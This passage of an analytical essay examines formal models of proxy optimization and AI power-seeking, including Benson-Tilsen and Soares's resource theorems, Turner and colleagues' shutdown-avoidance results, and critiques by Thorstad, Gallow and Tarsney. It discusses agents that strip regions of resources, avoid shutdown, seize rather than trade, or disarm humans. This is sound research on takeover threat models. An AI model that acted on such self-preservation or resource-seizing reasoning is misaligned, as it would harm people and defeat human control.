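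Suppose three attributes share 300 units and the true value is the sum of their square roots, so each attribute has diminishing returns. The proxy counts the first two attributes equally, as √s₁ + √s₂, and omits the third. The table shows one route to the proxy's optimum.

| Units of each attribute | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 200 | 14.1 | 28.2 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 140, 140, 20 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
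| 149, 149, 2 | 24.4 | 25.8 |
| 150, 150, 0 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The proxy rises throughout. True value also rises at first, so someone who judged the proxy by its early results would have thought it excellent. True value peaks at an even split and then falls, slowly at first. It is still close to its starting level when only 20 units of the third attribute remain, and most of the damage comes from taking those last 20. At (149, 149, 2), one more unit would be worth nearly eight times as much in the third attribute as in either of the others, but the proxy gives the robot no reason to put it there.

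Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a content recommendation website. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the designers measure only revenue and engagement, the proxy's optimum gives those two about 7.1 each. The total is then 14.1, assuming the other two cannot go below zero. They simulated every pair of attributes as the proxy, and optimizing each pair eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

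They also worked out when the loss has no limit. Roughly, going far enough in any direction has to lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable, and the lowest possible level of some omitted attribute has to be low enough. In the example with 300 units, that level is zero, and the loss stops at 24.5. If true value were instead the sum of the attributes' logarithms, which might suit something as vital as oxygen, it would fall without limit as the third attribute approached zero.

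An agent with the complete objective would stay away from a bad area of the space, but an agent whose objective leaves something out can be sent there by the omission. A referee for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, summarized the result as roughly that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some area of the space is arbitrarily bad. This makes the result sound emptier than it is, because it doesn't mention the omission.

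### When the proxy's optimum is actually worse

An omitted attribute can fall to its minimum without reducing total value, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) gives an example in which two attributes, x and y, share a budget of 5. If the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone, spending the whole budget on y maximizes both.

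Neth argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for unlimited loss does not identify the harmful cases well. It is too weak because a floor on the attributes may limit or prevent the loss. In one of his examples, true value is x + y, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither attribute can go below zero, and the proxy is x. The proxy's optimum is worth about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2), worth 4. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit, and a proxy can surely do harm even when such a limit exists.

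He proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Optimizing the proxy eventually pushes every omitted attribute to its floor, so under this condition the proxy's optimum must be worse than the starting state. In the example with 300 units, the condition holds for a start at (40, 60, 200), because the best state without the third attribute is worth only 24.5. It fails for a start at (290, 5, 5), because that state is worth only 21.5.

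Actual Balance is easy to accept when the objective is physical. If the omitted attribute is the number of living things, nearly everyone would agree that any world with none is worse than the present one. Neth also notes that the proof requires only that the proxy rise with each attribute it counts. It therefore covers proxies made entirely of things that nobody values for their own sake, such as entropy. Someone could reasonably dispute the two remaining assumptions. The first is that the optimizer reaches its optimum, and the result doesn't show how long that would take. The second is that keeping anything omitted takes resources away from the objective, which is false of the useful meadow and the barn's paint.

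Neth also objects that leaving attributes out is only one way to simplify. A proxy could respond to every attribute and still have too simple a form, as when the true value is a weighted sum with unknown weights and the proxy adds the attributes up. With the 300 units from before, a proxy of 1.01s₁ + s₂ + s₃ counts all three attributes and weighs them almost equally. But it is linear, so its optimum is a corner, with all 300 units going to the first attribute. The true value there is 17.3, which is worse than if the proxy had left out the third attribute. A proxy that keeps the square roots but gives the third attribute half its proper weight does far better, with an optimum of about (133, 133, 33) and a true value of 28.9.

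*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's point and proves that a proxy can be catastrophic even if it rises with every attribute people value. The paper proves only that such proxies exist and does not estimate how likely they are.

Experiments with badly weighted proxies have had mixed results. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports on agents trained with nine faulty proxies, some of which included the right considerations with the wrong weights. In a traffic simulation, penalizing lane changes too lightly led to behavior that was bad by the true objective, but penalizing acceleration too lightly did not. Underweighting health costs in a simulation of COVID policy did not lead to such behavior either. Wrong weights are therefore a less reliable cause of harm than omission is in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model,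 where an omitted attribute always ends at its minimum.

### Regions and resources

A shared budget represents competition rather abstractly. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) examines more directly when an agent would take resources from a place whose condition it doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare predicting a superintelligent system to playing against a far stronger chess program. The opponent cannot predict the program's next move but can confidently predict that it will win. The comparison is a response to some critics' objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do.

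The model's universe has n regions, and region i is in state sᵢ. At each step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Resources include energy, matter and technology, since a machine can make new actions possible. The agent follows the strategy that leads to the highest score, U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), which depends only on the states of the regions when it stops.

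The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. A *null action* is one that produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a region that produces new resources without using up any resources it needs to get started. Solar panels are the standard example, because they eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them.

By Theorem 1, if the agent is indifferent to region i and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there, then at least one optimal strategy includes an action that gains resources from region i. The agent might take the lunch, because doing so doesn't make it do any worse on its objective.

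Theorem 2 gives conditions under which an optimal agent must gain resources from a region it is indifferent to. Let u be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without resources from region i. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and a cheap lunch there would provide enough resources for a strategy b in the other regions, with U(b) > u. Then every optimal strategy gains resources from region i.

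Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region too little to leave it alone. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of Uᵢ. If U(b) > u + Δuᵢ, every optimal strategy still gains resources from region i. An agent that takes only null actions there can score at most u plus the highest value of Uᵢ. An agent that takes the lunch scores more than u + Δuᵢ elsewhere, plus at least the lowest value of Uᵢ. Since that lowest value plus Δuᵢ equals the highest, the second agent always scores higher.

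Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that these proofs are easy and will look trivial to anyone who already finds the conclusion obvious. The conclusion is also weaker than it may seem, since an agent that carried one useful bucket of sand off a beach would satisfy all three theorems. The theorems show that the agent will interfere with the region. Proving that it would strip the region bare requires showing that each further bucket is also worth taking.

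David Thorstad (2026) makes a similar complaint about the wider literature in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that predictions of AI disempowering humanity need a strong form of the claim that agents with very different goals will seek power, and that none of the leading defenses establishes this strong form. His earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges for power-seeking theorems, including the one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

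### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy world in which the agent does strip a region. Each region of the "Bit Universe" is a row of m positions, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X. The digits stand for two kinds of order and X for disorder. The agent can burn any 0 or 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns that position into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s, with each region's 1s multiplied by that region's weight.

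Suppose region H holds the pattern 01101001, which humans happen to value. Region G holds eight 0s and has a weight of 1. What happens to H depends on its own weight.

| Weight of H | H at the end | G at the end | Best score | Best score with H untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXXXXXX | eight 1s | 8 | 4 |
| 0.7 | X11X1XX1 | six 1s, two Xs | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 11111111 | two 1s, six Xs | 82 | 44 |

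When H has no weight, the agent burns the whole pattern and uses the eight units of energy to fill G with 1s. If it left H alone, it would have to burn half of G to fill the other half, and would score only 4. When H has a weight of 10, the agent burns part of G for the energy to overwrite the pattern with 1s. It destroys the pattern even though its objective now gives the humans' region the most weight.

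The same holds for regions of any size. If the agent is indifferent to a region and the other regions initially contain at least m 0s, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of that region's bits. If the region has a positive weight, at most one 0 remains in it. If two remained, the agent could have burned one and used the energy to turn the other into a 1.

The middle row is a small exception to the conclusion that the pattern is always lost. At a weight of 0.7, the agent burns the 0s and leaves the 1s alone, so a visitor could still work out the original from the positions of the Xs. The pattern survives by luck, since the agent keeps the 1s only because they are worth slightly more in place than as fuel.

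The toy world also makes the outcome more likely than it needs to be, because its score can only count 1s. No choice of weights could reward the agent for keeping a mixture of 0s and 1s. An objective that gave points for each position that matched the original would protect H if those points had enough weight. But the designer would have to write the pattern itself into the objective, not just give more weight to its location. The objective of turning as much matter as possible into human bodies has the same flaw.

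### Whether the agent would bother with Earth

A real biosphere has some value as fuel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that sunlight brings roughly 10⁷ joules a day to each square meter of land, and that the living matter on an average square meter holds 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Burning that matter would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. *But why would the AI kill us?* uses the same ratio, quoted from memory.

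By these figures, sunlight is a better energy source than the organisms. In a year, a square meter of land receives about 36 times as much solar energy as its living matter contains. Burning everything alive on land would release around 1.5 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in about 40 millionths of a second. An agent planning more than a few weeks ahead would want the land mainly for solar collectors, and the fuel from clearing it would be a small bonus.

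A powerful agent that can have both the asteroids and Earth scores higher with both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point against an argument they attribute to Tipler, that such an agent might leave humanity alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. They accept that space may offer far more than Earth, and that solar panels might be easier to set up and computers easier to cool in the asteroid belt. But the agent would ignore Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded. They find this hard to believe, given how easily humans have gained a surplus from the same resources.

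Their reply depends partly on the model's convenient assumption that the agent can act in every region at once. A real agent with a limited number of machines would have to choose where to send them first, and might reasonably leave Earth until near the end. But an agent built on Earth would start with Earth's resources because they are closest. Even if it left Earth until late, an agent that cared about the distant future would have plenty of time to get to it.

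Abundance helps much more if the agent cares about humans even slightly. By Theorem 3, the agent is certain to interfere only if its gain exceeds Δuᵢ, the most that the region's state can matter to it. Earth intercepts very little of the Sun's light, so if an agent could collect all the rest, even a very small concern for Earth could outweigh the energy gained by taking Earth's share.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a related argument that AIs might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. A state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. Svarc goes further and argues that the paper fails to substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity at all.

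The comparison with states works only if the agent's concern is for the right thing. Citizens who care slightly about foreigners already know roughly what is good for a person. The agent in the Bit Universe cared a great deal about region H and overwrote it. A small concern would protect people only if it were for something close to what they value, and a purely physical objective has no such term.

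Trade offers another reason for hope, but the economic case for it assumes that neither party can take what the other has. Economists have long known that, under this assumption, both parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Hall argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to profit from trade, and Waser argued that they would have to become ethical because cooperation is useful for almost any goal.

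Suppose an agent could get 30 units of energy from a region by trading with its inhabitants, or 100 units by seizing everything. If the seizure used 90 units, the agent would net only 10 and would do better to trade. If it used 20, the agent would net 80 and would do better to seize. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that Waser's argument for cooperation is reasonable while the machine is not much more powerful than the human race. Once the machine is much more powerful, cooperation lasts only as long as other ways of getting resources would use up more.

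### How far the model reaches

The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model always finds the best available strategy, which in the real world would require something close to omniscience. They argue that if a perfect maximizer would find a way to strip a region, a sufficiently powerful approximate one very likely would too, provided it could work out how. This is plausible, but it leaves open how capable a system has to be before it does this, and they say their model is unsuited to that question.

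The model also divides the world into independent regions that affect one another only through the agent's resources. In nature, regions affect one another directly. An agent that never entered the human region could still ruin it with waste heat from a neighboring one, or might have to keep one region healthy because another depended on it. Adding up a separate score for each region also cannot capture a preference for keeping at least one forest somewhere, because the sum gives the last forest no more value than any other.

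Finally, the agent is outside the universe it acts on. Nothing in any region can damage it or switch it off unless the modeler adds a special rule, and it treats other agents as predictable parts of the environment. This makes the model a poor test of Hall's and Waser's arguments, since how much an agent would lose by seizing a region depends largely on how the inhabitants would fight back. An agent that humans could switch off might have a good reason to keep trading with them, but it might also have a good reason to disarm them first.

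## What theorems about random rewards show

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource theorems apply only if the agent's objective is specified. Other theorems cover cases where the objective is unknown. If one action is best for most of the objectives an agent could have, an observer can expect that action without knowing which objective the agent has. Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the first formal theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They concluded that in many environments most objectives favor staying switched on and keeping options open. If such results also covered physical objectives, we would have less need to work out the extremes of each quantity separately.

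### Markov decision processes and power

The theorems are about *Markov decision processes*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the chance of each next state based only on the current state and action. A *reward function* gives each state a number, the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

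The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount rate* γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. An agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to anything beyond its next step, while one with γ near 1 gives most weight to where it will end up.

Suppose a robot stands at an entrance with two doors. One door leads to a shutdown state that the robot can never leave. The other leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the robot can stay forever in whichever room it enters. The robot can therefore end up in any of four places.

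Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step. E is the average over many possible reward functions.

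If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the robot can only stay there and the average reward is 1/2. The hallway has a power of 3/4, because the robot can pick the best of three rooms and the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4. With n rooms, the hallway's power would be n/(n + 1).

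A state's power depends on which reward functions the average includes. If the only possible reward were for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that one state usually has more power than another without choosing a single probability distribution over reward functions.

### What "most reward functions" means

They solved this by counting the ways to reassign any reward function's numbers among the states. Suppose the four resting places have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, because the other three numbers can then go to the rooms in six orders. A robot that cares only about its long-run average reward does best to shut down in those six cases and to enter a room in the other 18, which are three quarters of the assignments.

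The set of all reassignments of a reward function is its *orbit*. Turner and colleagues compare the orbit to an electorate in which each member votes for an action. "Most" reward functions favor one action over another if the first gets at least as many votes as the second in every orbit. A stricter version also requires the first action to get more votes in at least one orbit.

Each reward function in the orbit counts equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A claim that holds for most reward functions may therefore not hold for most robots.

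### The two main theorems

One theorem holds at every discount rate. Suppose the agent must choose between actions a and b, and the futures available after a include a copy of those available after b, meaning that swapping certain pairs of states turns b's futures into some of a's. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states involved only by choosing a or b now. Then a is optimal at least as often as b for most reward functions. If b never leads back to the present state, a also leads to at least as much power as b for most reward functions.

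The proof matches each reward function that makes b the better action with one that makes a the better action. Swapping the rewards of the paired states turns the first into the second. No two reward functions share a match, so a is better under at least as many reward functions as b is.

Exact copies are hard to find. Even the robot's small world has none, because the robot can reach the shutdown state in one step but needs two to reach a room. If γ is close to 0, the robot compares only the rewards of the hallway and the shutdown state, and each is equally likely to be higher. The three rooms affect its choice only when it looks further ahead.

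The other theorem concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, so only the states they visit repeatedly matter. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, an optimal agent ends up in the larger set for most reward functions, provided the two sets share no states with the remaining outcomes. Such an agent therefore tends not to settle in any particular resting state when several are available.

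A robot tends to avoid shutdown partly for the same reason it tends not to settle on any particular floor tile, which is that another state is likely to have a higher reward. But the robot can cross a tile on its way somewhere else, whereas it can't leave shutdown. If its best resting place is elsewhere, it has to avoid shutdown completely. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost can kill the player at once but a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions make staying alive the better choice, even though very few of them resemble the game's actual score.

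More power does not always make an action better. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can go to a state with power 3/4 or one with power 2/3. With random rewards, going to the state with power 2/3 is optimal two thirds of the time, because the other state is usually a detour. Similarly, the largest railway station gives a traveler the widest choice of trains, but a smaller station may have a faster train to most of the places worth visiting.

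The formula also counts everything an optimal policy could achieve, even if the agent doesn't know that policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which uses the best policy the agent knows. Under this version, an agent can gain power just by learning more about its surroundings.

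### Decision-makers that can be retargeted

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent does not have to be optimal. A procedure that chooses an outcome based on some setting, such as a reward function, is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can switch its choice from the first set to the second. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has n distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger one, and no two settings share any of these rearrangements, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set.

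In a simplified Pac-Man, the three outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, with values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks the highest value survives in four of the six possible orders, as does one that picks the lowest. A *satisficer* picks at random among all outcomes that are good enough. If good enough means at least 3, it always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0 and has an even chance of dying in the other four.

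The agent survives two thirds of the time because it is alive in two of the three possible outcomes. The same is true of an agent that tries to do as badly as possible, so the result has little to do with ambition. An agent that picked an outcome at random, ignoring the outcomes' values, would also survive two thirds of the time.

Some procedures cannot be retargeted. An agent that always walks into the ghost will do so whatever the rewards are. Incompetence can have the same effect. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which players explore a temple. The learning algorithm DQN explored too poorly to leave the first room, so rewarding it for items elsewhere could not get it to leave. A better algorithm might be able to fetch either a key in the first room or a sword further away. If it chooses the key because the key's reward is higher, swapping the two rewards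 will make it choose the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, because people value methods they can direct at many tasks.

### From counting rewards to counting microstates

A random reward function tends to have its optimum in the larger set of states because that set contains more states that could be the best. Similarly, a row of coins flipped at random drifts toward an even split of heads and tails because more arrangements are close to even. Structured states are a small minority of all states, which suggests that the optimum of a random reward function will tend to lie outside them.

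Turner and colleagues mention a robot in a room with a vase. The robot can break the vase but can't repair it, so breaking it immediately would give up options. Most reward functions therefore favor leaving it intact on the first move, but not necessarily afterward. Suppose the vase has one intact state and 999 distinguishable arrangements of shards, and the robot can make any of the thousand permanent. If every assignment of rewards is equally likely, the vase is broken in the best state 999 times out of 1,000. A robot that gives enough weight to future rewards might therefore protect the vase at first and break it later.

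Rewards are *exchangeable* if every way of reassigning them among the states is equally likely. If an agent can reach and stay in N states, rewards are exchangeable, and no two states tie for best, then each state has a 1/N chance of being the optimum. If a fraction q of the states are structured, the optimum is structured with probability qN × 1/N = q.

By Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, a structured macrostate with entropy ΔS below equilibrium contains exp(−ΔS/k) times as many microstates as the equilibrium macrostate. Equilibrium normally accounts for nearly all the microstates, so the structured macrostate's share of the total is also about exp(−ΔS/k). If rewards are exchangeable over microstates, this is roughly the chance that the optimum lies in the structured macrostate.

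The chance is extremely small for anything alive. The living matter in an average square meter holds 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Releasing that energy as heat at 300 kelvin raises entropy by about 3.3 × 10⁵ joules per kelvin, or 2.4 × 10²⁸ in units of Boltzmann's constant. Microstates with the energy spread out as heat therefore outnumber those with the energy still in living matter by about e^(2.4 × 10²⁸) to 1, a number with about 10²⁸ digits.

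This result follows easily from exchangeability and is not one of Turner and colleagues' theorems. It also has serious gaps as an argument about real objectives. One is that the calculation assumes an agent can steer a gas into any microstate and keep it there, which no real agent can do.

An example with ten coins shows how much depends on this. The coins keep reshuffling among all the arrangements with the same number of heads, as the molecules of a gas do. The agent can set only the number of heads, and its reward is the average over the arrangements the coins pass through. The table compares this case with two others. In each case, the rewards of the arrangements are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

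| What the agent chooses | What has its own random reward | Chance that all heads or all tails is best |
|---|---|---|
| The exact arrangement | Each arrangement | 2 in 1,024 |
| The number of heads | Each number of heads | 2 in 11 |
| The number of heads | Each arrangement | About 2 in 3 |

In the last row, the best choice usually has low entropy. With five heads, the agent gets the average of 252 random numbers, which is close to 1/2. With ten heads, it gets a single random number, which may be much higher. Exchangeable rewards can therefore favor disorder or order, depending on what the agent can control.

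The other gap, which matters more for physical objectives, is that a random reward over microstates is almost never simple. There are about 5 × 10²⁶³⁹ ways to rank the 1,024 arrangements of ten coins, and specifying a typical ranking takes nearly 8,800 bits. "As many heads as possible" takes five words and has an optimum with the lowest possible entropy, while "as even a split as possible" is about as short and has an optimum with the highest. Short objectives are a tiny, unrepresentative share of all possible rankings, so a count over all rankings is almost no evidence about them. An argument that a particular physical objective has a destructive optimum has to rest on the physics of that quantity and on competition over resources.

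### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Even for random objectives, showing that an agent would avoid shutdown is much weaker than showing that it would do harm. Thorstad finds a stronger claim missing from the case for AI risk. This claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would pursue some goal so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues' result would help to explain why people could not simply switch off an agent that already had such a goal, but it doesn't show that an agent would have one.

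Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say that they do not yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower others, and that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Thorstad adds that power in their sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save whales would seek it too. He also points out that agents with several goals often pass up useful things. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank for it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

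That comparison is persuasive for an agent with a mixture of values, but much less so for one that maximizes only captured energy, since its score doesn't include fairness. Thorstad could reply that nobody is likely to build such an agent. That may well be right, but it wouldn't change what the optimum of a physical objective looks like.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. He finds that the agent leans toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that give it more options later. He does not find a general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology.

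He argues in part that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't going to try to become one, because it would take a long time and he would probably fail. Likewise, an agent that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop on the way to develop new technology.

Keeping options open is also different from taking power over people. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans could close off some of an agent's options, because it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that valued having many possible futures might prefer a world with people in it, since they could do things it would never do alone. But people can also close off an agent's options, above all by turning it off. Which effect is stronger depends on the situation and cannot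 be determined by counting reward functions.

One natural reply to Gallow is to count whole plans instead of single acts. Suppose an agent has ten possible plans and nine of them begin with improving its technology. If each plan is equally likely to be best, the agent starts by improving its technology nine times out of ten. When a reader argued similarly that most agents with random desires would gather power early and use it later, Gallow answered that he was not at all confident what random desires would favor in that kind of decision. He also distinguished agents that choose a plan at the start and stick to it from agents that decide again at each step. The ten-plan argument works best for agents that stick to a plan, and it assumes that most plans involve improving technology.

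Gallow's doubts have less force once the objective is known. He warns against assuming that a superintelligent agent can acquire resources with little downside, because a downside is whatever the agent does not want, and nobody knows what a random agent wants. But we know that an agent that maximizes captured energy would count energy spent on machinery as a downside and would not count a ruined landscape. The resource theorems then give a more direct answer than any count of random desires.

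### Dreamland

Thorstad reverses the theorems' conclusion by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and the robot's world still has three rooms outside it. Dreamland then contains the best of the 100 resting places in 97% of all reward assignments. The same reasoning that made the robot avoid shutdown now implies that it should enter Dreamland and stay.

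Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, engineers can easily make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them accordingly, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do. He has considerable sympathy for the second view.

For real objectives, the second view is surely right. An agent that wants to capture energy gains nothing from counting sheep, whether there are 97 ways to count them or a billion. A defender of the theorems can reply that this breaks one of their conditions, because rewards inside and outside Dreamland are no longer exchangeable, but must then also explain why rewards should be exchangeable between shutdown and the three rooms. The size of the majority depends on the number of states in the model, which is partly the modeler's choice.

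The same objection applies to the entropy calculation. A gas in equilibrium is like Dreamland in that it has an enormous number of microstates that differ in ways nobody would notice or care about. Physicists have good reasons to count them all when predicting how the gas will behave, but those reasons do not apply to what an agent values. If an objective treated all of the gas's microstates alike, the gas would count as one outcome to compare with a forest, however many microstates it had.

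### When power can rank an agent's options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He considers an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, rather than one that collects rewards at each step. The agent maximizes expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its values are random in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to have a high value, no pattern of values is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost never values all outcomes equally.

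In this setting, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something extra, an agent with random rewards is more likely to choose it. If the position expands the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will take at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that survival, information and all-purpose resources often expand the range, though real choices rarely expand it without giving something up.

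Many choices do require giving something up, and power may then not rank the options. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. Which option is better depends on how the agent's values are distributed.

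| The agent's values | Score if it rules out one outcome | Score if it boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the single bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the best chance of the single good one. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all such positions can correctly predict the choices of random agents without further information about what they are likely to value. Predicting an agent's behavior from its interest in power therefore sometimes requires knowing more about its goals.

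Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever it valued. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that his results are more informative if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining such power. They are much less informative in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest has limited control and trying to gain more is risky.

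This partly answers Gallow and Thorstad, because the appeal of near-absolute power doesn't depend on any special feature of the agent's values. But the agent still has to weigh the downsides of pursuing that power, and it may not try if its prospects are already very good. An agent that maximized captured energy probably wouldn't have such good prospects without that power, since a shell of collectors around a star would capture far more energy than most of what it could build on Earth.

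Such power does not always come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any toppings that one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one agent can get its preferred outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. A physical objective that required the matter in people's bodies would create this kind of conflict. Tarsney's results alone do not show that conflict is typical.

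### Goals that come from training

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can infer very little about any given agent from a fact about reassigned rewards, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean this person was close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would produce many more criminal rearrangements without making the person any more dangerous.

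In his earlier paper, Thorstad made a related objection that the theorems leave out the designers. He argued that people do not choose reward functions at random, so the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

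In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to add training to the model. They assume that an agent learns a goal that fits everything it did in training. Many goals may fit equally well. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same behavior. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

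Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where it can either shut down or carry on. It can never return from there to a state it visited in training, so training doesn't constrain the rewards that the agent's learned goal gives to the states ahead. Swapping those rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well.

In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to certain other states repeatedly. Krakovna and Kramar take a goal whose best policy is to shut down and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these repeatable states. Carrying on then becomes the better choice if the agent can collect the higher reward often enough that its discounted total exceeds the value of receiving it once. At γ = 0.9, any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in meets this condition.

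With n such states, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, if ties count as avoiding it. With 99 such states, this share is at least 99%. As γ approaches 1, more states meet the condition, so the share can rise.

Krakovna and Kramar state the assumptions this result requires. The agent must learn a goal, and each compatible goal must be equally likely. No reward can be negative, because an agent that expected negative rewards from carrying on might do better by shutting down. They also assume a complete break between training and the new situation, which is extreme, since most systems meet a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar circumstances.

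Thorstad would reject the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. He accepts that simple agents sometimes learn the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect the keys and ignore the chests. But he expects such mistakes to become rarer and milder as systems train on a wider range of material. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, and its answer rejected the plan on sensible moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about what a much more capable agent would do after long training toward a measurable target.

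Turner has also become more cautious about what the theorems cover. Turner and Tadepalli note his later argument that a trained system need not adopt reward as its goal. Reward changes the system during training, much as praise may change a child's habits without making the child want praise above all else. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function may therefore not describe the policy that training produces. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, though he still thinks retargetability could apply to realistic agents. His warning is mainly about predicting trained systems. If an agent did maximize a physical quantity, the result would depend on the quantity and on what the agent could reach.

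## How much information a safe objective must contain

Counting random reward functions gives little evidence about short objectives, because nearly all reward functions are long. But an objective's shortness limits what its optimum can contain. This argument goes back to the January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

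### The claim that value is fragile

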